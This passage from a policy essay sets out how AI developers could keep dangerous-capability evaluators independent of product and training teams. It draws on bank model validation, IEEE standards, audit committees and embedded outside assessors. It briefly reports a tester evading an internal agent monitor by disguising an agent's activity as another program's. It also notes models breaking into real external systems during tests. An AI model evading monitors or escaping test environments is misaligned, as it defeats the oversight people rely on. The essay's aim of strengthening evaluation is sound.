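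| Staff needed | A full team to design and run tests | A few specialists who can challenge assumptions and rerun important tests |
| Main source of bias | Wanting to release the model | Attachment to one's own tests, and pressure on evaluators |

Some developers already use something like these reviewers for certain launches. The Frontier Model Forum calls them methodology reviewers and says they may identify where a different approach would lead to a different conclusion. It also describes preregistration, in which evaluators write down their questions, scoring rules and statistical methods before testing begins. A reviewer could then compare this plan with what the evaluators did. The Forum cautions that testers often discover flaws in an experiment only once it is under way, so a fixed plan can be a handicap. If the reviewer had to approve each change, evaluators could still fix such flaws,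 but it would be harder for them to make only the changes that lower the score.

Treating the evaluation as the model fits the bank rules better, because it gives validators an estimate to check. This check is also easier to neglect, because a company that has moved its evaluators out of the training team may think it has finished, even though nobody outside the evaluation team has examined the tests. But the company still needs evaluators who are independent of the training team, because someone reviewing the tests for a few days may not discover that the evaluators put too little effort into elicitation.

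A company with few specialists might have its biology evaluators review the hacking tests and its hacking evaluators review the biology tests. European bank rules don't let model developers and validators swap roles like this, but for a small AI developer the swap would probably still be better than no review.

### Where AI developers differ from banks

A bank can compare its forecast of 200 defaults with the number of borrowers who default. An AI developer that forecasts catastrophes should hope never to have such data. In the invented example, an estimate of one extra attack every ten years implies a 74% chance of none in the first three years, while an estimate of one every hundred years implies a 97% chance. Three years without an extra attack would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate over the higher one. They would be strong evidence against an estimate of one extra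 attack a year, which implies only a 5% chance of none in that time.

Schuett noted that developers often have to rely on forecasts because they have little historical data. Banks face a milder form of this problem with large corporate borrowers, who rarely default. How far capability assessments can inform decisions about risk is still unsettled, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) classifies the question as a challenge to traditional risk management.

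Developers can still check some of their evaluators' claims against later events. If evaluators conclude that a model can't break into a certain kind of network, and users later get it to break into one, the conclusion was wrong even if nobody was hurt. A company could keep a record of such errors and use it to judge its evaluators. The record would be incomplete, because a released model's safeguards may prevent users from discovering what it can do. It would also cover only the claims about ability, not the assumed number of attackers.

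A bank that underestimates defaults will probably find out within a few years, whereas an AI developer may never find out that it approved a dangerous model on weak evidence. An unbiased first judgment is therefore more valuable to the AI developer, which strengthens the case for separation. But the developer will also struggle to learn whether separating its evaluators made their judgments better.

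Bank validators also have the backing of supervisors, who can inspect a bank's files and act against unsafe practices. A validator can warn an impatient manager that a supervisor may one day read the objection. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, outside assessment of frontier AI developers was voluntary and assessors depended on the companies' goodwill for access. An evaluator who can't appeal to an outside authority depends more on the company's own rules about who can stop a launch.

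Supervision can fail even where it exists. The US aviation regulator could not match private salaries and lacked the expertise to understand a flawed flight-control system on the 737 MAX, which it mistakenly classified as low-risk. Brundage and colleagues add that managers often overruled technical experts who raised concerns.

A bank may use the same loan-default model for years, but AI models change much faster. Brundage and colleagues report that some companies invalidated outside assessors' earlier results by updating models during testing, or substituted weaker versions without notice when their systems were overloaded. One advantage of keeping evaluators inside the company is that they should find it easier to insist on a fixed copy. A fixed copy solves only part of the problem, though, because a model can become more dangerous in practice without changing. Gomez and colleagues point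 out that assurance about a model decays as people find new prompting strategies and ways around its safeguards.

AI evaluators also have to consider adversaries. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* contrasts risks from accidents or the weather with AI risks from malicious people or from AI agents taking unwanted actions. Some borrowers lie on their loan applications, but most defaults happen because a firm runs out of money. A bank can therefore learn a lot from the average borrower, whereas an AI evaluator has to worry about a single attacker finding a method the testers missed. For this purpose, penetration testing may be a better template than bank validation.

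Mistakes in evaluating AI models also harm different people than mistakes in evaluating a bank's models. JPMorgan lost its own money on trades that its faulty model made look safer, so its executives had a selfish reason to want an accurate one. With frontier AI, much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues. The article compares this with product testing by UL, an American testing organisation paid by the manufacturers whose products it tests. Despite the apparent conflict of interest, that arrangement works because the buyers, who demand the tests, are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. An AI developer's customers may not press for strict tests of whether its model helps someone attack a stranger. A large bank's failure also hurts outsiders, so the difference is one of degree, but it suggests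 that AI developers have a greater need for evaluators who can resist commercial pressure.

Finding such evaluators may be harder than giving them a separate boss. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, according to an article in Fortune (2026). A developer that wanted both an evaluation team and a separate group to review its tests would have to divide a small number of experts between them. Moving its best tester to the review group might improve the reviews but weaken the tests.

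Bank validators also rely on developers to explain and document their choices, which AI developers may find increasingly hard to do. Bodkin and colleagues say Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose stopping work on any contribution that the people responsible cannot explain to the auditors, until those people fix the problem. If AI also writes the software that runs the danger tests, a similar check for evaluators might be useful, because a reviewer learns little from questioning an evaluator who doesn't know how the test works.

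### What the American revision changes

Even SR 11-7 did not require American banks to give validators a separate chain of managers. American guidance now offers even less support for one, because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies place more weight on the rigour of a review than on how the bank is organised. Bodkin and colleagues take the agencies' exclusion of generative AI as a sign that even the most mature form of risk management does not yet cover the technology.

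The exclusion of generative AI matters most when the model being validated is the AI itself. An evaluation that turns trial results into an estimate of risk is ordinary statistics, apart from any AI that marks the answers, so the agencies' reasons for excluding generative AI apply to it much less. Several large banks also validate generative AI voluntarily, according to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, which predicts that supervisors will come to expect the practice, as they did with SR 11-7.

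The agencies still want reviewers to have independence and standing, so an AI developer could cite the revised guidance to support independent review, but not to support any particular organisational structure.

European banking law is a better authority for separating evaluation from development, because it sets conditions on the structure itself. It also suits an AI developer's circumstances better. Judging a review by its rigour makes sense if someone can later compare its forecasts with outcomes, or if a supervisor has time to go through the files. An AI developer has almost no catastrophic outcomes to compare with forecasts, and may have no supervisor who examines its evaluators' work. Outsiders could at least check who the evaluators report to and what determines their pay.

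The European rules are legal requirements, but nobody has established that they make bank models more accurate. They also let validators report no higher than senior management. At an AI developer, the senior managers who receive the evaluators' findings may also be the ones who want to launch the model.

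## Reporting lines that would free evaluators from product leadership

An evaluation team can have its own manager and still depend on the people whose work it checks. Engineers who write software for spacecraft and weapons faced this problem long before AI developers did. IEEE 1012, their standard for verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need), divides independence into three kinds.

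### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE (2005), the engineers' professional body, defined the three kinds in the 2004 edition of the standard, which IEEE (2025) has since replaced:

- Technical independence means that the checkers did not help develop the system. They form their own view of the problem and use their own tools. If they share tools with the developers, they first test those tools for errors that could hide a fault.
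- Managerial independence means that the checkers work in a different organisation from the developers and the project's managers. They choose what to test, how and when, and they send their findings to the developers and the project's managers at the same time, without anyone's approval.
- Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so that nobody can spend it on a development problem.

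Suppose an AI developer's evaluators have never trained a model and report to the chief risk officer, but borrow their computing power from the head of training. They have technical and managerial independence but not financial independence. When a training run falls behind, the head of training takes back most of the chips, and the evaluators can run only 10 attempts at each hacking task instead of 50. If the model succeeds on 4% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, it has an 87% chance of solving the task at least once in 50 attempts but only a 34% chance in 10. The model's score would fall even though nobody had asked the evaluators to change anything.

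*Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies study of the Space Shuttle's software, describes an office in a similar position at NASA in the early 1990s. The safety and quality office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director rather than to the Shuttle programme, but the programme provided part of the money for its checks.

A team can also have plenty of money but no say over what it tests. It might test thoroughly for help with biological weapons while the product head excludes hacking from the tests. A team with its own boss and budget can still lack technical independence if it borrows the training team's test software. If that software cuts off each of the model's attempts after ten minutes, the evaluators will get the same low score as the training team.

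IEEE also graded five common arrangements. In the one it called "internal", a company's own employees check its software, and IEEE rated this only conditionally independent in all three respects. It wrote that regulations and standards generally require checkers from a separate organisation where an error could cost lives. By that measure, no in-house evaluation team is independent enough to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. But IEEE assumed that the development group would control an internal team's budget, and an AI developer could give that control to someone else. The definition of financial independence covers the team's budget but omits the evaluators' own pay and shares.

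### One dispute under four in-house designs

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in five days. The model has just scored 54% on the evaluation team's hacking test, above the company's capability threshold of 50%. The product head calls the test unrealistic because the practice network had no human defenders. Adding defenders and repeating the test would take two weeks, delaying the launch by at least nine days.

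The product head may be right about the defenders. The score is also imprecise, because a test of 100 tasks gives a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 64%. A good reporting line would therefore ensure that whoever decides hears both the finding and the objection and has no strong personal reason to prefer either, even if the evaluators sometimes lose.

In most companies, that person is the lowest-ranking manager in charge of both testing and delivering the model. The table shows who controls what under four in-house designs and a fifth that brings in outsiders.

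| Design | Pay and budget | Scope and deadlines | Who receives findings | Who can delay the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the training team | Head of training | Head of training | Head of training | Head of training, or anyone higher who hears of the problem |
| Separate teams under one executive | That executive | Head of evaluation proposes the scope; the executive sets the dates | The executive | The executive |
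| Separate teams under different executives | Chief risk officer, within a total set by the chief executive | Chief risk officer sets the scope; the chief executive sets the launch date | Chief risk officer, then the chief executive | The chief executive |
| Evaluators managed by the chief executive but answerable to a board committee | The committee approves both | The committee approves the testing plan; the chief executive sets the launch date | The chief executive and the committee | The chief executive or the committee |
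| Outside evaluators working inside the company | Their own employer sets pay; the developer, donors or both supply the money | An agreement with the developer | The developer, and later the public | The developer |

When the evaluators belong to the training team, the product head has to persuade only the head of training, who promised to deliver the model on time and whose bonus probably depends on it. The head of training may sincerely think that a test without defenders is a bad test, tell the evaluators to fix it, and leave the 54% out of the launch report. Nobody higher up would learn of the dispute. This design is fast, because evaluators who attend the trainers' meetings can report a problem the same day. But the National Academies warned that checkers who work this closely with developers risk unconsciously approving a group's faulty decisions.

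A separate evaluation team has a head whose job is to report its results, so findings are harder to lose. If the heads of evaluation, training and product all report to one executive, that executive will settle disputes between them. An executive rewarded for launches and revenue may propose a compromise of launching on schedule and repeating the test afterwards, which gives the product head everything and the evaluators only a promise to retest. The head of evaluation also needs this executive to approve next year's budget, and may start describing failing scores as "close to the threshold" as a result.

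Hiring evaluators from another company does not free them from product leadership if they still answer to the same boss as the developers. Outside contractors checked the Space Shuttle's software, but they reported to NASA at the same level as the contractors who wrote it.

If evaluators and product teams report to different executives, a dispute between them goes to the chief executive. The National Academies pointed out that checkers with separate managers still feel pressure from corporate profit, and the chief executive is usually the person most responsible for profit. But the chief executive also has to answer for disasters. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A chief executive who fears such a lawsuit has a reason to take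 the 54% figure seriously, and a product head with a sales target may not have that reason.

The chief risk officer is the weak point of this design. An officer who delays a launch over a finding that turns out to be wrong will find it harder to delay the next one, and will be tempted to object only in clear cases. The officer might then not object to a less clear result, such as a score four points over the threshold on a test with a known flaw, even if no one applies pressure. The European Central Bank favours a similar separation for large banks, but those banks also have a supervisor who reads their files.

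Bank internal auditors have a fourth arrangement, with two reporting lines. The Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Supplemental Policy Statement*, which applies to institutions with more than $10 billion in assets, describes a head of internal audit who answers to the board's audit committee on the audit plan, the findings, and his or her own performance and pay. The committee approves the auditors' budget and staffing every year, approves the hiring of the head of audit, and meets with him or her without senior managers when needed. For everyday administration, the head of audit reports to another senior manager, preferably the chief executive.

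If the evaluators had the same arrangement, the head of evaluation could call the committee's chair directly when the chief executive sided with the product head. The committee would be the lowest authority over both sides whose members had no launch target to meet. Directors may still hold shares that rise with a launch, or owe their seats to the chief executive, so the design works best if the committee's members have neither tie.

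It could also fail because the committee might not meet in time. The Federal Reserve wants audit committees to meet at least four times a year. A committee that met only that often would have about a 5% chance of a scheduled meeting in any given five-day period. The Federal Reserve also expects regular contact between meetings, but an AI developer would need something firmer, such as a rule that the committee meets within 48 hours of a request from the head of evaluation. The directors would then need help to judge whether human defenders would have changed the result. If they hear only from the product head and the head of evaluation, they may side with whoever speaks better.

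Evaluators could have the same reporting line as internal auditors without becoming auditors themselves. The internal auditors Schuett proposed would still have to check the evaluators' work.

The chief executive may also be a poor choice as the evaluators' everyday manager. Having bank auditors report to the chief executive keeps them out of any department they audit, but an AI developer's chief executive may have publicly announced the launch date. The Federal Reserve allows a different manager if the audit committee records its reasons and checks at least once a year that the auditors remain impartial. An AI developer could use the same exception to put its evaluators under, say, the general counsel.

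### Outside evaluators working inside the company

In IEEE's scheme, "embedded" checkers are the developer's own staff and the least independent type. But AI researchers now use the word for people from another organisation who work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's.

Outside evaluators who work within a company can find problems they would miss from outside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. By changing one setting, the tester could make an agent's activity look as though it came from a different program, and the monitor would then ignore it. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for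 meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before outsiders usually test the final version. Apollo Research has an interest in concluding that embedded evaluators are necessary, since it wants to do this work, but METR's discovery supports that conclusion.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only limited material, such as customer data and some details of a model's design.

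OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations a month later. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

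Critics said that the access OpenAI gave outside assessors fell short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors could talk freely only to pre-approved employees and could not read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. The limit on conversations probably matters more than it sounds, because the employees most likely to know about a suppressed score are the ones who ran the test. They would have to trust that talking to an outsider would not harm their careers.

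Financial ties can also compromise outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profit evaluators in Anthropic's planned pilots would use their own funds, but Anthropic would still control whom it invites back, just as polluting plants in Gujarat did with their auditors.

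In the hypothetical dispute, outside evaluators would not share a manager with the product head. The chief executive would still decide, and the evaluators could only make it harder to overrule them. They might warn a senior employee or the board, if their agreement allowed it, and later publish that the company had launched a model that scored above its own threshold. But the developer would normally have time to check a draft for errors and secrets, so the report would probably appear after the launch.

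The outsiders might also have no right to examine the 54%. OpenAI's first agreements focus on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, and on the safeguards around them. For the foreseeable future, the developer's own staff will usually still have to run the hacking test before every launch. Outside evaluators are therefore better used alongside one of the in-house designs than in place of it.

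Charnock and colleagues recommend several ways to strengthen the role of outside evaluators, including a continuous presence at the developer, a detailed public report at least every quarter, and a right to take serious concerns to the board. They also recognise that evaluators who stay for years may grow close to the people they assess, so they recommend that the evaluators' colleagues who do not work at the developer review the findings from time to time.

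### Rules that support a reporting line

A reporting line determines who hears a dispute, but evaluators must also be willing and able to raise one. The first supporting rule is that their pay should not depend on launches. A developer can easily remove launch bonuses, but shares are a harder problem because an evaluator who owns $1 million of them gains $50,000 if a launch raises the company's value by 5%. The developer could give evaluators cash instead of shares, although it might then lose good candidates to the training team.

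Performance reviews can do similar damage. The Institute of Internal Auditors' guide *Standard 1110* warns that auditors may hesitate to report bad news if their pay depends heavily on the audited department's satisfaction. An AI developer would create the same problem by asking the training team to rate how helpful the evaluators had been. The training team can still say whether the evaluators understood the model, as long as someone else decides the evaluators' raises.

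People responsible for releasing a model on schedule should not control the evaluators' budget. The company could set aside computing power and staff time for tests before training begins, and require the board committee's consent to reduce them. The Federal Reserve expects audit committees to compare the hours that auditors planned with the hours they worked. Directors of an AI developer could learn from a similar comparison. If the evaluators planned 2,000 hours of testing and completed only 900, the directors would know to question a reassuring score.

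The head of evaluation also needs a right to reach the board without asking permission, and regular private meetings make that right easier to use. If they meet every month, the head can raise a worrying result in ordinary conversation, rather than in a rare emergency call that would amount to an accusation against the chief executive.

Anyone who overrules a finding should have to give written reasons. In the invented dispute, the chief executive might write that human defenders would probably have stopped the model, that the launch will go ahead on Friday, and that the company will switch off the model's hacking tools if it also scores 50% or more in a repeat test with defenders. Two weeks later, the evaluators could check whether the product head's complaint was right. The note should name the person responsible for the repeat test and go to the board committee. At JPMorgan, nobody followed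 up after reviewers accepted a promise to automate a risky spreadsheet.

Charnock and colleagues similarly want developers to explain publicly why they have rejected any important recommendation from outside evaluators. A private note is less embarrassing to the company, so the chief executive may be more candid in it. The notes would also form a record. If, after ten launches, the chief executive had overruled the evaluators eight times and repeat tests had supported the evaluators in seven of those cases, the committee would have good evidence that someone was applying the wrong standard.

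None of this helps if the company can freely fire the head of evaluation, so the board committee should have to approve that person's hiring, pay and dismissal. More junior evaluators are harder to protect, because a manager can move them to other work and call it a reorganisation. The Federal Reserve asks that audit committees hear about significant changes in audit staffing. The same practice for evaluation staff would at least alert directors if half the team moved to product work after an unwelcome result.

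Bank auditors who come from another department should not audit their former work for their first year. A researcher who moved from training to evaluation could follow the same rule, but the drawback would be greater because major releases are about 110 days apart, so a year covers roughly three models. A developer with few experts might let a former trainer help design the test but leave the scoring to others.

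### Powers to advise, delay and veto

Evaluators with all these protections might still have no power except to advise. Bank internal auditors are mostly in this position. The Federal Reserve says that they may recommend restricting a line of business until its controls work, but senior managers and the audit committee receive the recommendation and decide. If an AI developer copied this arrangement exactly, its evaluators could recommend against a launch but could not delay it while others decided, and the model would be released on schedule unless someone intervened.

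A power to delay reverses this. The head of evaluation could hold the launch for up to 14 days, long enough to repeat the test with human defenders, unless the board committee lifted the hold. If the repeat test gave 41%, the company would have lost nine days but would have better evidence for launching. If it gave 56%, the result would have refuted the product head's objection.

Evaluators with a veto could block the launch for as long as they liked. This would give them the strongest protection against being ignored, but they would have to decide whether the company should accept the remaining risk, which their test alone cannot settle. The 54% is evidence of what the model can do. The decision also depends on the company's safeguards, what rival models already make possible, and what users would gain. The evaluators might become too cautious, since people would blame them for an attack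 but seldom thank them for a useful product. They would also face far more pressure, because the product head would have nobody else to persuade.

The best division is probably to let evaluators delay a release and to reserve the veto for the board committee. But if the evaluators used all 14 days before every release, they would take up about an eighth of the time between models, and managers would start planning around the hold or trying to remove it. The company could limit the hold to scores above a threshold and to tests that the evaluators could not complete. It could also let the evaluators hold back only part of a model, so that in the example, the model might launch on Friday without its hacking tools while the test continued.

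### Whether a separate team is easy to ignore

The main objection to separation is that it moves evaluators away from where people make decisions. Trainers may stop inviting them to meetings, tell them about new models late, and treat their reports as a formality. The US Air Force told the National Academies that the further its software checkers were from day-to-day development, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. An evaluator in the training team might persuade a colleague over lunch to fix a problem that a separate team would still be writing up a week later.

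This is a good argument for having evaluators work near the trainers, but it doesn't settle who should manage them. In the "integrated" arrangement, one of five that IEEE graded, the checkers have separate management and funding but work side by side with the developers and review unfinished work. IEEE accepted that this weakens their technical independence, since they may start to share the developers' assumptions. An AI developer could reduce that risk by having the evaluators follow a model throughout training and then asking a colleague who had not done so to review the final score. IEEE's rule that findings go to developers and managers simultaneously would also help, because the trainers would get the findings as quickly as from their own staff.

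Physical closeness helps evaluators find problems but gives them no power to get the problems fixed. The developer should therefore require an evaluation report for every launch, so that evaluators could refuse to sign it if they were ignored. The trainers would then need the evaluators and would have a reason to give them the model early. The Air Force also believed that the presence of capable checkers encouraged developers to work more carefully. That is the opinion of an organisation that had paid for such checkers, and nobody seems to have tested it at an AI developer.

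Evaluators inside the training team are also easy to ignore, and it is harder to find evidence afterwards that this happened. When an executive overrules a separate team, there is a finding, a decision and usually an email, but there may be only a new score when a head of training asks the evaluators to improve a test.

### Who oversees the testers

Evaluators who don't report to product leadership still need someone to check their work, because it is dangerous. They take versions of a model that do not refuse harmful requests, give them hacking tools and try to elicit their strongest performance. Charnock and colleagues summarise cases from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' real computer systems during tests.

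Evaluators also have a conflict of interest when deciding whether a test is safe to run. Testing a model with realistic tools and connections gives better evidence than testing it in an isolated environment, and isolating the environment properly takes time that evaluators would rather spend on elicitation. They should therefore not make this decision alone. Product leadership would be the worst choice to oversee them, since it could use a real safety concern to stop a test that was about to produce an unwelcome score.

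A better candidate is the company's security team, if it reports to neither the evaluators nor the product head. Its staff could inspect the test environment beforehand, approve any connection to the internet and stop a test that went wrong. Internal auditors could periodically check that the evaluators had followed the security team's conditions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators examine the same controls, although they knew of no case in which anyone had tried it. If a model escapes, someone other than the evaluators should investigate. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research after the attack on Hugging Face, but they could not question the model involved, and OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from their report.

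If a security team has the power to stop tests, an executive could also misuse that power to launch an untested model. The executive might press the team to halt the hacking test on day three and then point out that no score had crossed the threshold. The company can prevent this by treating a stopped test as a missing result and delaying the launch until the evaluators can finish the test safely.

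## What evaluators and training teams should share and withhold

The main drawback of separating evaluators from the training team is that evaluators lose the team's knowledge of which tools a model learned to use, which prompts suit it and which version has the fewest restrictions. Without that knowledge, they tend to underestimate the model. Companies that separate the teams therefore have to give evaluators a lot of information. They also have to limit what evaluators share with the training team, because a test stops measuring danger once the training team can train a model on it.

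### What separation costs in elicitation

Suppose a model can complete 60% of the tasks in a hacking test when testers draw out its full ability, and the company's capability threshold is 50%. A team inside development knows the model well enough to draw out all of that ability, but it wants a launch, and its debatable scoring choices take off 6 points, for a score of 54%. A separate team without the developers' help scores fairly but misses 15 points of ability, so its score of 45% falls below the threshold. With full access to the model and the developers' advice, the separate team would miss only 3 points and report 57%.

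| Team | Reported score | Conclusion | True ability at which the team would wrongly clear a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside development | 54% | Over the threshold | 50% to just under 56% |
| Separate, without help | 45% | Under the threshold, wrongly | 50% to just under 65% |
| Separate, with full access | 57% | Over the threshold | 50% to just under 53% |

In this example, a separate team without access is less accurate than a team inside development. The separate team is more accurate only if its error from weak elicitation is smaller than the inside team's error from bias. A real company doesn't know the size of either error, though GPT-4 Turbo's hacking scores showed that elicitation gaps can be huge. A company should therefore be slow to move its evaluators out of development until it is ready to give them the access they need.

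The delay grows if each new model is only a little more capable than the last. Suppose ability starts at 50% and rises by 5 points with each release, about every 110 days. The separate team without help would clear three models in a row that had reached the threshold, so it would raise the alarm about 330 days late. The inside team would be 220 days late, and the separate team with full access would be 110 days late.

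Developers can allow for some error by setting an alert threshold below the capability level that concerns them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes alert thresholds well below the company's "critical capability levels". If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. But this margin is meant to cover progress between tests. If evaluators underestimate a model's score by 15 points, they use up a 15-point margin before the next model has improved at all. A wider margin would help, but it would also cause more false alarms about models whose capabilities the evaluators had elicited well.

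A company can estimate how much of a model's ability its evaluators miss by giving them a model that has been on sale for a year, withholding the tricks that users and developers have found since, and comparing their results with the model's best known performance. It could also compare the evaluators' tools with those used to get its advertised scores, since everyone wants those scores to be high. For example, Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt each task in a software-repair benchmark several times and then rescore its attempts. If evaluators ran the same benchmark with their own tools and scored 15 points lower than the announced score, their hacking scores would probably be too low as well.

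### What evaluators need from the training team

The most detailed account of what evaluators need, a January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, covers external evaluators and distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which makes measurements less noisy. With white-box access, evaluators can examine all the model's internal workings and retrain it. The paper recommends the deepest access when a launch depends on the result or a model is much more capable than earlier ones. It bases the levels on published research, expert discussions and the wording of a European code of practice, so it does not establish how much each level would raise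 a score.

In-house evaluators need the same things, and the training team or its managers control most of them:

- Checkpoints from several stages of training, and the final model. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version, and only limited extra tests on the final one, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The company judged the two versions to be similar. Evaluators with copies of both could check such a judgment for themselves.
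- Versions without refusal training. If the model in the example refused one in five of the tasks it could complete, its score would fall from 60% to 48%, which is under the threshold.
- Permission to fine-tune, or retrain, the model on examples of the skill in question. Someone who stole the weights could do the same.
- Computing power. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 10 points either way. Halving it takes 400 tasks. Charnock and colleagues warn that limits on how often evaluators can query a model may leave them with too little data for a statistically significant result.
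- Time. Outside evaluators may get anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. A longer period lets them design tests for the particular model, fix faults in the software and run the tests again.
- Training records. If the training data included published solutions to the test's tasks, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Evaluators also need the results of the training team's own tests, which may reveal abilities they had not thought to look for.
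- The developers' advice. A model that learned to edit files with one set of commands may do badly with another, and an outsider could easily mistake this for a lack of ability.

The model's written reasoning can also help evaluators tell whether the model was unable to do a task, refused, or apparently didn't try.

This access creates risks. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use an unrestricted model to plan a cyberattack, and that leaked details of a company's safeguards would help attackers. They suggest controls from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and access only to what each job requires. These controls are easier to apply to employees, because the company has already vetted them and they work on its machines. In-house evaluators therefore have less reason to test a model through the same narrow interface as an outsider.

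Taking advice from the training team lets that team influence the result. One of its members might suggest a better prompt, or argue that an alarming success shouldn't count. The evaluators could try any suggestion that might help the model do better, but have someone independent of both teams review any that would lower its score. This would make it harder for the training team to talk the evaluators into a lower score, while still letting them correct a real mistake. The evaluators should also ask for advice in general terms, because a question about how the model handles long sessions at a command line reveals much less than a copy of the task.

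### When developers run the tests

A company with too few elicitation experts for two teams could let the training team run the tests and have a small independent team review the design, read transcripts of the model's attempts and repeat a sample of the tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes similar checks by outside assessors, and the limits it describes apply equally to internal reviewers.

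Reviewing the design can reveal that a test measures the wrong thing. A reviewer might notice that a hacking test rewards skill at puzzles, or that its tasks are so hard that they can't detect the kind of help a novice would need. The Forum says such reviews are most useful early, while the testers can still change the design, but cannot catch mistakes that appear only when the tests run.

Reading transcripts can catch those mistakes. Suppose a model's true ability is 55% and the training team elicits all of it in a test of 100 tasks, but reports 49% because it marks six successes as failures. In those six tasks, the model got into the practice network by a route nobody had planned. If reviewers read a random 20 of the 51 transcripts marked as failures, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the six. Correcting a single mark would bring the score to the threshold, and a sensible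 reviewer would then read the other 31 transcripts.

If the training team never gave the model a useful tool, the transcripts will show real failures but not whether the model could have succeeded with that tool. Repeating the tests with the same tools would produce the same low score, so the reviewers should try their own improvements on part of the sample. Repeating tests is more useful for catching software mistakes or results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt. Because models don't answer identically each time, a small difference between the original and repeated scores is only weak evidence of such a problem.

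The Forum says that assessors usually repeat results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but a model whose abilities were poorly elicited may score far below the threshold, and its results may then go unchecked. Once the training team has finished, the reviewers should therefore pick some tasks at random to repeat, much as inspectors in Gujarat repeated pollution readings without warning.

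This compromise is cheaper than a second full team and keeps more of the developers' knowledge. Its main weakness is that the training team sees every question it runs. The independent team should withhold some tasks and run those itself, even if it is less able to draw out the model's full capabilities. If the model did much better on the withheld tasks than on similar ones that the training team ran, the reviewers would have good reason to investigate.

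### A held-out test from writing to retirement

A held-out test is one whose questions and answers the company keeps from the people and processes that train the model. Keeping them secret takes work at every stage. If an evaluation team drafts new hacking tasks with a chat assistant that saves conversations for training, the test may leak before anyone has used it. The evaluation team can put a unique string of characters in every file, so that the training team can search its data for the string and remove any copy without reading the tasks. The evaluation team should store the finished test where trainers and automated data collection can't reach it.

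Running a confidential test exposes its questions, because the model has to read them and the company's systems may log them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google's trial of a technical solution for outside evaluators, in which a small Gemini model took confidential tests inside a secure computing environment. Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. Before this, one side had to trust the other with its secret, though contracts and promises not to log the questions gave some protection. A company could use similar technology to hide questions from its own training team, but it would still need to make sure that the evaluators had elicited the model's full ability.

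Evaluators are most tempted to reveal a test after a bad result. Suppose the model scores 60% on the 200 tasks and the company tries to get it under 50% by training away its hacking ability. The training team reasonably asks which tasks the model completed, and the evaluators hand over the list. The team then trains the model on those tasks until it fails many of them. Suppose each round of training removes 30% of the model's remaining successes on the test but only 3% of its successes on other hacking tasks.

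| Rounds of detailed feedback | Score on the original test | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| One | 42% | 58% |
| Two | 29% | 56% |
| Three | 21% | 55% |

After one round of feedback, the original test would clear a model that could still complete 58% of new tasks. This can happen without any cheating, because the trainers are fixing the problems they were told about. Detailed feedback can also inflate a score, because a model that practises on the tasks may memorise the solutions and look more dangerous than it is.

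If the evaluators withhold the test tasks and say only that the model is too good at exploiting badly configured servers, the trainers have to write their own examples. Any fall in the test score is then more likely to reflect a fall in the model's ability. The evaluators should still describe urgent faults in full, such as a way out of the test environment. They can replace any tasks that the description gives away.

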